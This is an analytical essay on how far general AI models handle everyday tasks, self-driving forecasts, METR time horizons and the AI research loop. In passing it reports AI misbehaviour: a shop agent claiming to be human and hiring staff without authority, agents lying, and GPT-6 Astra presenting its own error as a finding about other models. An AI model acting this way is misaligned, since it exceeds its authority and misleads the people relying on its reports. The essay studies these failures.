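Further training in physical reasoning didn't seem to help. Google DeepMind trained Gemini ER 1.5 specifically for robots, but it scored 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the large improvement one might expect.

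All these models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them several times. The results are good evidence that a model could excel at examinations and still lack the sense to look for a missing colleague, but they are poor evidence about models released in late 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations", and an experiment that Anthropic ran twice shows how quickly one aspect of performance changed.

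### Programming a robot dog

In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each a four-legged robot. The teams had to connect to the robot's camera and lidar, write software to steer it and track its position, and program it to fetch a beach ball by itself. Only one team could use Claude, and it finished its tasks in about half the time, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). Claude Opus 4.1, the company's best model at the time, couldn't do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

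Ten months later, a newer model could. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the programming tasks three times. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved commands, but otherwise didn't help.

| | Time for the four tasks that both teams finished | Lines of code written |
|---|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
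| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

The comparison slightly favors Claude, since the people were novices with an unfamiliar machine and programming is among the things AI does best. The tasks also aren't everyday ones, because most adults couldn't connect to a lidar sensor without training.

The mundane part was returning the ball to its starting point. With a handheld controller and some practice, people learned to nudge it there gently, correcting the robot whenever the ball rolled off course. Claude wrote a program that moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it roughly the right way, but the program controlled the ball too poorly to bring it back. The human teams' programs had also failed, so Claude was no worse than they were at automating the job, but unlike Claude, the people could also do it by controlling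 the robot themselves. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do so with more time and better supporting software.

They note that Anthropic hadn't made a concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. The improvement came from making the models better in general. This is what one would expect if skill at one kind of task carried over to another, although here it carried over only to the parts of robotics that consist of writing code.

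### Running a small shop

Running a shop takes more ordinary judgement and hardly any programming. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with customers. It lost money, sold tungsten cubes well below cost after employees persuaded it to, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

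The second phase went much better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), weeks with a loss largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, but it had also rewritten the instructions and added tools. The model could now check what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Because all this changed over the same period, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more capable model.

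Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was to make the shopkeeper follow a procedure of researching prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but they were realistic. The earlier model could probably have done this research if told to, but it lacked the habit of checking, which most new shop assistants pick up after a mistake or two.

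A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. Both agents were the same underlying model and, as Anthropic points out, had many of the same blind spots, so a second copy of a model is a weak check on the first.

Employees who tried to trick the shopkeeper still succeeded. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 American law forbids. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire them as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. It also accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted, and then announced that another employee was the new chief executive.

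Few human shopkeepers have heard of the onion law, so that mistake is weak evidence of poor common sense. The vote is stronger evidence, because an ordinary adult would have wanted some proof. But Anthropic's staff were harsher than normal customers, and the shop handled honest customers reliably. People also stocked the shelves, approved purchases and helped the agents out of some of these situations, so the shop never ran on its own.

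Andon Labs has since opened an AI-run shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists problems across Andon Labs' projects, including lying, poor long-term planning and a continuing vulnerability to manipulation. These are observations from a few businesses rather than measured failure rates, but they suggest that the difficulties in Anthropic's office weren't unique to that office.

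### Freelance projects and office work

The largest recent improvement is in paid digital work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, created the Remote Labor Index from projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. They wanted to know whether agents that had mastered tests of particular skills could handle longer and more varied jobs (Tech Brew, 2025). An agent succeeds at a project only if a judge considers its work at least as good as the human professional's.

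When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects. The best score was still under 5% by mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best result therefore rose from six of the index's 240 projects to 99 in 13 months, and nearly all of the increase came after mid-2026.

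Even a 41.3% success rate can save a client money. If a freelancer charges $500, a client who tries the agent first and hires the freelancer only when the agent fails saves about $207 in fees on average. The client saves money overall if running the agent and checking its work cost less than that.

Although these projects aren't mundane tasks, they bear on everyday competence because they are so varied that no developer could have built a separate system for each. But they also leave out much of what a working adult does. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an Epoch AI review of the index and two similar tests, Brand and Burnham (2026) found that the tasks were well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. A freelancer also has to find out what a vague client wants and notice when the brief makes no sense.

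Epoch AI has tried to capture more of this by testing models on its own employees' work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the October 2026 round, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders scored the results against the standards Epoch applies to its staff. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model, and anything less means a manager would reject the work or send it back.

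The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is not 65% of the way to automation, because the models tended to meet the easier requirements and miss the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts but still produced a cluttered one, while a human designer made a simple one.

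In the next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

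A model can easily average 82% without passing any tasks if each task has many requirements. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. To pass half the time, it would need about a 97% chance of meeting each one. Average scores like this can therefore rise for years with no visible effect on anyone's job, and then a fairly small further gain can make many tasks worth automating.

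Epoch's choice of tasks also makes the result look worse for AI. It removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always be ones they can't.

The reasons for failure resemble those on the Remote Labor Index. A reader of the paper by Hong and colleagues noted that 45.6% of the failures in the index's launch results involved work below a professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. The reader also noted that GPT-5 succeeded at four of the 240 projects, or 1.7%. The same model scored 57% under the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, so a model can score respectably on separate cognitive abilities and still almost always fail to combine them into finished work.

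### The car-wash question

Early in 2026 many people tried a much simpler test. They asked chatbots whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Several leading chatbots recommended walking because the distance was so short, overlooking the fact that the car has to be there.

Missing knowledge can't explain the mistake, because the same models could describe exactly what happens in a car wash. They seem to have answered as if this were the common question of whether a short trip is worth driving. But a single question shows only that a model can make this kind of mistake, not how often it does so in ordinary use, and people who share such questions online choose the ones that models get wrong.

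A correct answer from a newer model is just as hard to interpret. The model may have become better at considering what a plan requires, or its training data may have included thousands of people discussing this question. A tester can distinguish between these explanations by changing the story. For example, someone with a broken suitcase might ask whether to take it to the repair shop on the next street or leave it at home to save effort. A model that has only learned the answer about car washes could not rely on it here.

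Even then, a few correct answers are only weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model that gets ten new versions right in a row could still be wrong about a quarter of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the tester would need about 300 correct answers in a row.

When developers fix one kind of mistake, models often still make similar ones. In Anthropic's office, better instructions reduced the AI shopkeeper's unwise discounts, but customers then tried other tricks. In Sharrock and colleagues' experiment, a model tried to take the robot down a flight of stairs. It began avoiding stairs once the researchers told it that the robot had wheels, but nobody could write down every such fact in advance. Later, a model drove the robot over the edge of some stairs while approaching to photograph them as a warning.

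However, if someone argues that language models can never handle a certain kind of question, and a later model reliably handles new versions of it, the argument was wrong, no matter how the developer achieved the improvement. This happened with Brooks's questions about Frisbees. People may find new failures in later models, and those may be fixed just as quickly.

### General-purpose models as drivers

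Driving would be a good test of whether AI models' competence in some tasks carries over to others, because automated driving once relied entirely on specialised systems. Developers now build some driving systems on models first trained on text and images from the web.

In October 2024, Waymo described EMMA, a version of Google's Gemini that it had trained further on driving. EMMA takes in camera images and written information such as the route, and it writes out the car's future positions as text, as a chatbot writes a sentence. Training one model to plan a path, detect objects and map the road made it better at all three. But EMMA was a research project with serious limits. It could handle only a few camera frames at a time, couldn't use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

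NVIDIA released a related model, Alpamayo 1, in January 2026. It has about ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that are set during training, and it produces a path and a written explanation for it. NVIDIA intends developers to use it mainly to train smaller models that can run inside a car. One reason is speed. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 40 metres in three seconds, so a model that needs three seconds to process a scene can't control the car on its own.

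Both companies' systems show that a general-purpose model is a useful starting point for a driver, as it is for a household robot. But both companies had to add a great deal of driving data, so the systems don't show that a model like Claude can drive on general capability alone. A general-purpose model should help most in unusual scenes. One that has read about roadworks and police directing traffic might understand a ramp closure sign even if its driving data contained few of them. Its reliability and speed at this would have to improve before it could solve Waymo's trouble with closed lanes.

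Language models can also help in a more limited way. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani et al., 2026) mentions a system that uses a language model to read local traffic laws and correct a car's plans. According to the paper, this works well for written rules but less well for how a street's shape affects smooth driving, which no law describes.

The paper's own experiment tested how well driving skill transfers from one city to another. The researchers trained a small driving model to imitate recorded human driving in Boston, then tested it on simulated streets in Singapore, where people drive on the left. The model reached its goal in only 42% of the nine-second scenes.

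Instead of recording drivers in Singapore, they used a lane-level map and basic facts such as speed limits to build a simulator, and filled it with copies of the model. A copy received +1 for reaching its goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. To stop the cars from finding strange but effective ways to collect points, the researchers also penalised them for abandoning what they had learned from people. Roughly, training maximised

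reward − 0.08 × D(π₀, π)

where π₀ is the model trained in Boston, π is the new one, and D measures how far the new model has moved away from actions that the old one considered likely.

After this practice, different versions of the model succeeded in 87% to 94% of the scenes. In a typical run, failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and those involving a collision from 3.9% to 0.7%. A model trained to imitate 3,200 scenes of real Singapore driving succeeded in only 55%. Recorded human driving scored 88% when the researchers converted it into the simulator's limited set of movements, so these scores don't mean that the cars drove better than people.

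If this works on real roads, it could make expansion to new cities much cheaper. But the experiment is poor evidence of general driving skill, because the same practice on a map of Boston helped much less in Singapore. The model had to practise on each city's own streets, which took a billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 28,000 hours of simulated driving. That is roughly 1,400 times as long as the teenager in LeCun's example spends learning to drive. A person who learned to drive in Boston may find the first hour in Singapore uncomfortable but doesn't need to learn to drive again.

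The simulator also gave each car the positions of nearby vehicles and lanes, so the experiment didn't test whether the cars could detect these themselves. Wang and colleagues warn that their models could fail in rare situations, with incomplete maps or where local customs differ, and they don't claim that the method is ready for use. They also cite work by Wayve, a British driving company, which found that a large model can drive in a new city without local data if the city is similar enough to those in its training data. The model still needed human demonstrations for cities with very different traffic.

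### How far the skill carries over

General-purpose AI models are becoming competent at more kinds of digital work. The model that raised the best score on the Remote Labor Index to 41.3% is also strong at programming and science, and a system good at only one trade could not have reached that score. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are broad but uneven.

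The unevenness isn't simply a divide between mental and physical tasks. Claude set up an unfamiliar robot in minutes, but the shopkeeper accepted a made-up election result and GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery. In both failures, and in the butter deliveries, the model carried on with a plan without checking its assumptions about the situation. The examples involve different models and span more than a year, so they don't measure a trend. But the most recent is from October 2026, so the weakness has evidently not disappeared.

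This matters more for everyday tasks than for mathematics, because homes and shops have no equivalent of a proof checker to catch mistakes. I would therefore like to see Butter-Bench repeated with current models. If a model with no special training for the task usually noticed that the person it was bringing butter to had left, and asked where to find them, I would consider that better evidence that general-purpose models are acquiring everyday competence than another ten-point gain on the Remote Labor Index.

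## What past forecasts about self-driving cars show about AI forecasts

Nobody can check most forecasts of superintelligence yet, but many forecasts about driverless cars were for dates that have now passed. Sceptics cite them as a warning, because some of the people building the cars made confident predictions that turned out to be wrong. How wrong they were depends a lot on exactly what they predicted.

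### The forecasts and what happened

People have used "self-driving" for three achievements that could be decades apart: a first driverless service in part of one city, a wide service across many cities, and a car that can drive anywhere. The table sorts forecasts from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and Chris Urmson, formerly of Google. Most appear in Brooks's 2019 essay or in the comments under it.

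| Forecaster | Forecast | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015 | Teslas fully autonomous by 2017 | Driving anywhere | Private Teslas still need a supervising driver |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | Driving anywhere | Not done by May 2019 |
| Musk, 2017 | People can safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years | Driving anywhere | Not met |
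| Musk, 2019 | A million Teslas in 2020 that nobody needs to watch | Driving anywhere | Not met |
| Musk, October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | Wide service | He cut the target to about 60 within weeks |
| Urmson, 2018 | Tens of thousands of driverless vehicles around 2020 or 2021 | Wide service | Waymo had about 4,000 in October 2026 |
| Urmson, 2019 | Small services within five years | First service | Met |
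| Urmson, 2019 | A phase-in over 30 to 50 years | Wide service | Open until at least 2049 |

The only forecast here that clearly came true was about a first self-driving service. Musk always predicted that cars able to drive themselves anywhere were one or two years away. Electrek reported that in autumn 2025 he still expected customers' cars to drive unsupervised by the end of the year. When someone has expected a breakthrough within two years for a decade, their latest date is almost no evidence of when it will happen.

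Musk had also wanted Tesla's robotaxis in six more cities by the end of 2025, but none of them had the service by then. Dallas and Houston got it in 2026. Teslarati, a news site friendly to Tesla, reported that the cars there had no safety drivers and that each city's service area was roughly 25 square miles. But Brooks wrote in July 2026 that all of Tesla's robotaxis had a human driver on board or in a car close behind. If Teslarati is right, Musk was only months late with these two cities, but he had narrowed his goal from cars that could drive anywhere to cars that drive within a small area.

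In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks also tracks 20 predictions that circulated among executives in 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. This record is weak evidence of what well-informed people privately believed, because executives have to attract investors and engineers, and that is hard for a company that expects success to take 25 years.

### Scoring Brooks's own predictions

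Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. These are the main ones about driverless taxis:

| Prediction | No earlier than | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A first service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Correct |
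| Similar services in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Correct, since Waymo reached ten in 2026 |
| Similar services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Almost certainly correct |
| A service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, even in a limited area | 2032 | Disputed |
| Service on every street in Greenwich Village and in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Open |

A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. Brooks predicted that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and he would score that as correct even if no such lane ever opened. The ten-city prediction is impressive because Waymo reached ten cities only a year after the date Brooks gave. But he also expected people to drive the same cars themselves at other times, which hasn't happened.

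In his July 2026 review, Brooks declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early. He expected Waymo to finish the year with about ten cities and doubted that it could reach 50 in 2027. Waymo has grown faster than he expected, reaching 15 metropolitan areas by October. But to reach 50 by the end of 2027, it would still have to add 35, or about two and a half a month, compared with about one a month in 2026.

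The prediction for 2032 is harder to score. In January 2025 Brooks acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he had predicted, eight years ahead of his date. He didn't count it as a miss because remote staff help the cars and passengers can't choose their stops as freely as in an ordinary taxi. On about two dozen rides in 2025, the app set his pickup point, and the car rarely dropped him right at his house.

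Brooks puts cases like this in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble what he said would take much longer but differ from what companies had promised. His other example is flying cars. In 2018 the term meant a vehicle that could both fly and drive on roads, but companies now use it for electric helicopters without wheels.

Brooks's complaint about remote staff has some merit. Companies did promise cars that would drive themselves, and he expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis make money. But he set a different test in 2019, when he bet that Tesla would have no autonomous taxis by the end of 2020. To count, the taxis had to run without a human safety driver, carry paying members of the public who chose the destination, and share ordinary streets with human drivers. Waymo meets all three conditions, and none of them rules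 out remote help.

He also applies the rule inconsistently. In July he allowed remote help when scoring the 50-city prediction, which he wins either way. If he allowed it for the 2032 prediction too, his only remaining argument would be the restriction on stops. That argument is better, because the original wording required "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off locations. But a service that usually leaves people a short walk from their door comes very close to meeting that requirement.

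Brooks could fairly use "hemming and hawing" to mark a result as disputed, but he counts such predictions as accurate, which seems too generous. He was wrong about when the public could use a service of this kind, though he may still be right about when one will run without remote help.

### Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the opposite mistake by expecting driverless cars too soon. Early in 2016, he bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. Only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline, so he lost (Christiano, 2023, *Self driving car bets*).

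He had put the chance at 60% in April 2016 and lowered it to below 50% by 2018. Looking back, he thought 30% to 40% would have been reasonable in 2016, and 10% about as unreasonable as 60%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the field, and he thought he should have given more weight to experts' doubts about obstacles they found hard to put into words.

The dozen bets he lost all depended on nearly the same event, so losing them is only modest evidence against his way of forecasting. Suppose we trust two forecasters equally, and one gives an event a 60% chance while the other gives it 30%. The event then doesn't happen. The first forecaster gave that outcome a 40% chance and the second gave it 70%, so our confidence in the second should rise from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or about 64%.

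Christiano also disputes the common claim that nearly everyone was wildly optimistic. Most experts and technology workers he spoke to thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on driverless cars thought it was crazy. In his view, the optimism came from company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. If he is right, the record is far stronger evidence against a few vocal forecasters than against expert judgement.

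His next forecast was more accurate. In July 2023 he guessed that the public would be able to hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest American cities in about two and a half years, or around January 2026. Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025 and 14 by September 2026, so it probably reached his threshold within months of that date.

For AI in general, he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 there would be systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. Driverless cars had made him slightly more cautious about this forecast, but he thought the two cases differed in an important way. People working on driverless cars had thought his forecast for them was too optimistic, whereas the AI researchers he most respected thought 30% by 2033 was too low. He had also spent thousands of hours on the subject of AI. One reader replied that extra hours don't help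 someone whose basic model is wrong.

The difference in insiders' views is some evidence for faster progress, but people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. Christiano also chose which researchers to trust partly by their records over the previous ten years, when AI was improving quickly. Optimists would have better records from such a period even if progress were about to slow down.

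### Forecasts for mathematics, coding and physical work

Driving is only one of many tasks for which people have made forecasts, and some of the others came much earlier than expected. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. They asked when AI would have an even chance of being able to do various tasks. These are some of the median answers, converted to calendar years:

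| Task | Median forecast | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | Late, since robots are still much slower |
| Write readable code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Early |
| Drive a lorry | 2027 | Partly met, on limited routes |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | More than 20 years early |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose which ones to prove | 2060 | The proofs came decades early, but people still chose the problems |

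The researchers were wrong about the order as well as the dates. They expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI could match the best mathematics students. Their forecast for lorries looks fairly good by comparison, so the experts in this survey weren't unusually bad at predicting progress in driving.

Forecasters made the same kind of mistake about mathematics. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

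Later surveys show how unstable such answers are. In 2022, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers a year later, the date was 2047. The same researchers gave 2116 when asked about automating every occupation, though a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. The different wording changed the answer by 69 years.

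### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has tried to measure progress in different fields on one scale. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI is expected to complete half the time. The length is how long a skilled person takes, not how long the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff time human experts on software tasks, run each AI on the same tasks six times, and fit a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

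P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the AI's horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software tasks give a β of about 0.6. An AI with a two-hour horizon would have a 65% chance at a one-hour task and a 35% chance at a four-hour task. Its chance would reach 80% only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes or less.

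If the same curve held at the extremes, the AI would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks. The calculation still shows why an AI with a long horizon can be a poor choice for work that has to be right every time.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other fields, including Tesla's driving software. Driving has no separate tasks to time, so METR used a website where Tesla owners record disengagements, the moments when the person takes over. METR counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements happen at random, once every k hours on average, the chance of driving for t hours without one is e^(−t/k). The horizon is the drive length at which this chance is 50%, which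 is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k hours.

For example, the website's data showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). METR assumed speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, which average 40 if the car drives equal distances on both. At that speed, the car would go an average of 8.5 hours between critical disengagements. Its horizon, the time it has a 50% chance of driving without one, would be about 5.9 hours, but it would have a 99% chance of avoiding one for only about five minutes.

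The fields differed most in how fast they improved. In software, mathematics and science questions, horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's software took about 20 months to double its horizon. METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

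A forecast depends heavily on which field's rate of improvement it uses. Going from one critical disengagement every 340 miles to Patel's figure for humans, one mistake every 400,000 miles, takes about ten doublings. That would take 17 years, until about 2042, at 20 months per doubling, but less than three and a half years at four months per doubling. These times are only illustrative, because a disengagement isn't always a mistake that would have caused a crash.

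### Problems with the driving trend

METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but left it out because it doesn't publish the necessary figures. The 20-month figure therefore describes only one company, which had not yet solved the problem. Waymo was already selling driverless rides in 2025, so a forecaster who applied the figure to driving as a whole that year would have wrongly expected a long wait for them.

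The Tesla data is also unreliable because owners choose where to use the software and what to record. In January 2025, when Musk was claiming exponential improvement, Fortune (2025) used the same website to report that the newer software went only 40 miles between critical interventions in cities, up from 21. Roth reports in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* that the overall figure later appeared to improve twentyfold with version 14.1, then fell almost back to its old level with the next release. At METR's rate, a twentyfold improvement should take about seven years, so much of the jump probably came from how people collected the data.

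More basically, a long drive isn't a long task in METR's usual sense. METR says that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because no problem depends on the others. Similarly, the fifth hour of a drive seldom depends on the first the way the last stage of a software project depends on earlier decisions. So the driving horizon mostly measures how rarely the car makes mistakes, while the software horizon also measures how complicated a job the AI can manage.

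Even within software, two doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

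The software trend has held up better. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and again found a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

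Since then, AI has improved at software tasks faster than at least one expert forecast. At the start of 2026, the best AI that METR had measured could do five-hour software tasks about half the time, and the long-run trend implied that this length would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. A METR researcher made forecasts for the year and, a month later, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that they already seemed "much too conservative". By May, METR was warning that it couldn't measure reliably above 16 hours because its tasks were too short.

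*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the AI systems remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

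### Whether driving is a good guide

The best reason to treat driving as a precedent is the gap Christiano describes between "pretty good" and "actually good enough". He found this gap much larger than he had expected from benchmark scores, first in driving and later in his own machine learning work. He expects it throughout the field. A reader of his post added that solving the main technical problem often reveals many smaller ones that nobody had planned for. The reader concluded that AI will probably assist people in most jobs well before it can replace them.

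AI research shows signs of a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Forecasts from the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long as either company's. Some gap is unsurprising because work inside a company is much messier than a test with clear instructions and automatic scoring, but few people would have guessed one this large.

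The delay such a gap causes depends on the rate of progress. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take more than eight years at the rate METR found for Tesla's software, but 20 months if each doubling took four months. Naam argues that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast. If so, the delay would be longer. But four months is a short time for measuring a trend, and the same comparison a year from now would be far more informative.

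There are also good reasons to think driving is unusually slow to automate. Christiano considers it a mistake to expect the need for reliability to delay the automation of most jobs as much as it has delayed self-driving cars, because software engineers, for example, can check their work before it is used.

A car's battery also limits how large a model the car can run. Another of Christiano's readers estimated that Tesla's self-driving chip used about 36 watts, or less than 1% of the battery over ten hours of driving. A chip that used a hundred times as much power would drain about two-thirds of the battery in the same time. AI companies face no comparable limit in data centres, and making models larger has been one of their most dependable ways to improve them.

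The choice of driving as the example also affects the conclusion, because people discuss it so often partly out of disappointment. Someone who used mathematics as the precedent would have just as much evidence for concluding that experts are far too cautious about AI. The 2016 survey suggests that experts have been poor at predicting which tasks AI would be able to do first. This is a reason for wide uncertainty in both directions rather than for adding ten years to every date.

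Driving is therefore quite a good precedent for predicting when companies will let AI do high-stakes work with nobody checking it, because a small, promising service can take many years to spread. But it is a poor precedent for predicting when an AI will first make a major discovery, since that takes only one success and the failures can stay in the laboratory.

People will probably argue about human help in AI research the way they argue about Waymo's remote staff. If a company announces that its AI can do a scientist's whole job, critics will ask who chose the problems and how often people stepped in. Forecasters can avoid some of that argument by stating in advance how much human help they will allow. Neither Brooks in 2018 nor most of the executives he criticises did this.

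## Whether rapid AI progress depends on physical skills

AI research is cognitive work, so AI systems that became good at it could speed up their own development without learning to drive or fold laundry. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

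Good also thought that someone would probably build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. *I. J. Good*, from Boys Who Cried AI, lists this among failed predictions. But Good's argument is about what would happen once the machine existed, so the missed date doesn't refute it.

### The research loop

Good's argument started with a machine that already surpassed everyone. A newer version assumes only AI systems that can do the whole job of an AI researcher. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if a company had such systems but could never get more chips. Progress would then have to come from better software, including model design, training methods and training data.

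In one round of the loop, an AI system might think of a change to the way models learn, write the code and train a small model to test it. It would read the results, keep the changes that worked and use them to train a large model. The company would then run many copies of the new model, which would start the next round. The AI does its part of this work on a computer, and if a chip breaks, a technician can replace it.

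The loop won't necessarily accelerate, because improvements get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and if this pattern continues, each later doubling is faster still. Efficiency would then become infinite after eight months, so in reality some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration.

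Forethought summarises this with a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. Epoch AI put r at about 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. At 1.4, each doubling would take 18% less time than the one before, and at 0.8 it would take 19% more.

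The estimate slightly favours acceleration. However, it measures research effort by the number of researchers, and their computing power for experiments also grew during those years. Some of the progress that the estimate attributes to researchers may have come from the extra computing power.

### Chips, power and laboratories

The loop depends on the physical world most clearly through its need for chips. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and training a large model can take months. Forethought replies that better software also lets experiments and training use less computing power, so both could keep getting faster. This argument holds if small experiments reliably predict what will happen in a large model. It is much weaker if researchers have to test their best ideas at full scale and the full scale keeps growing.

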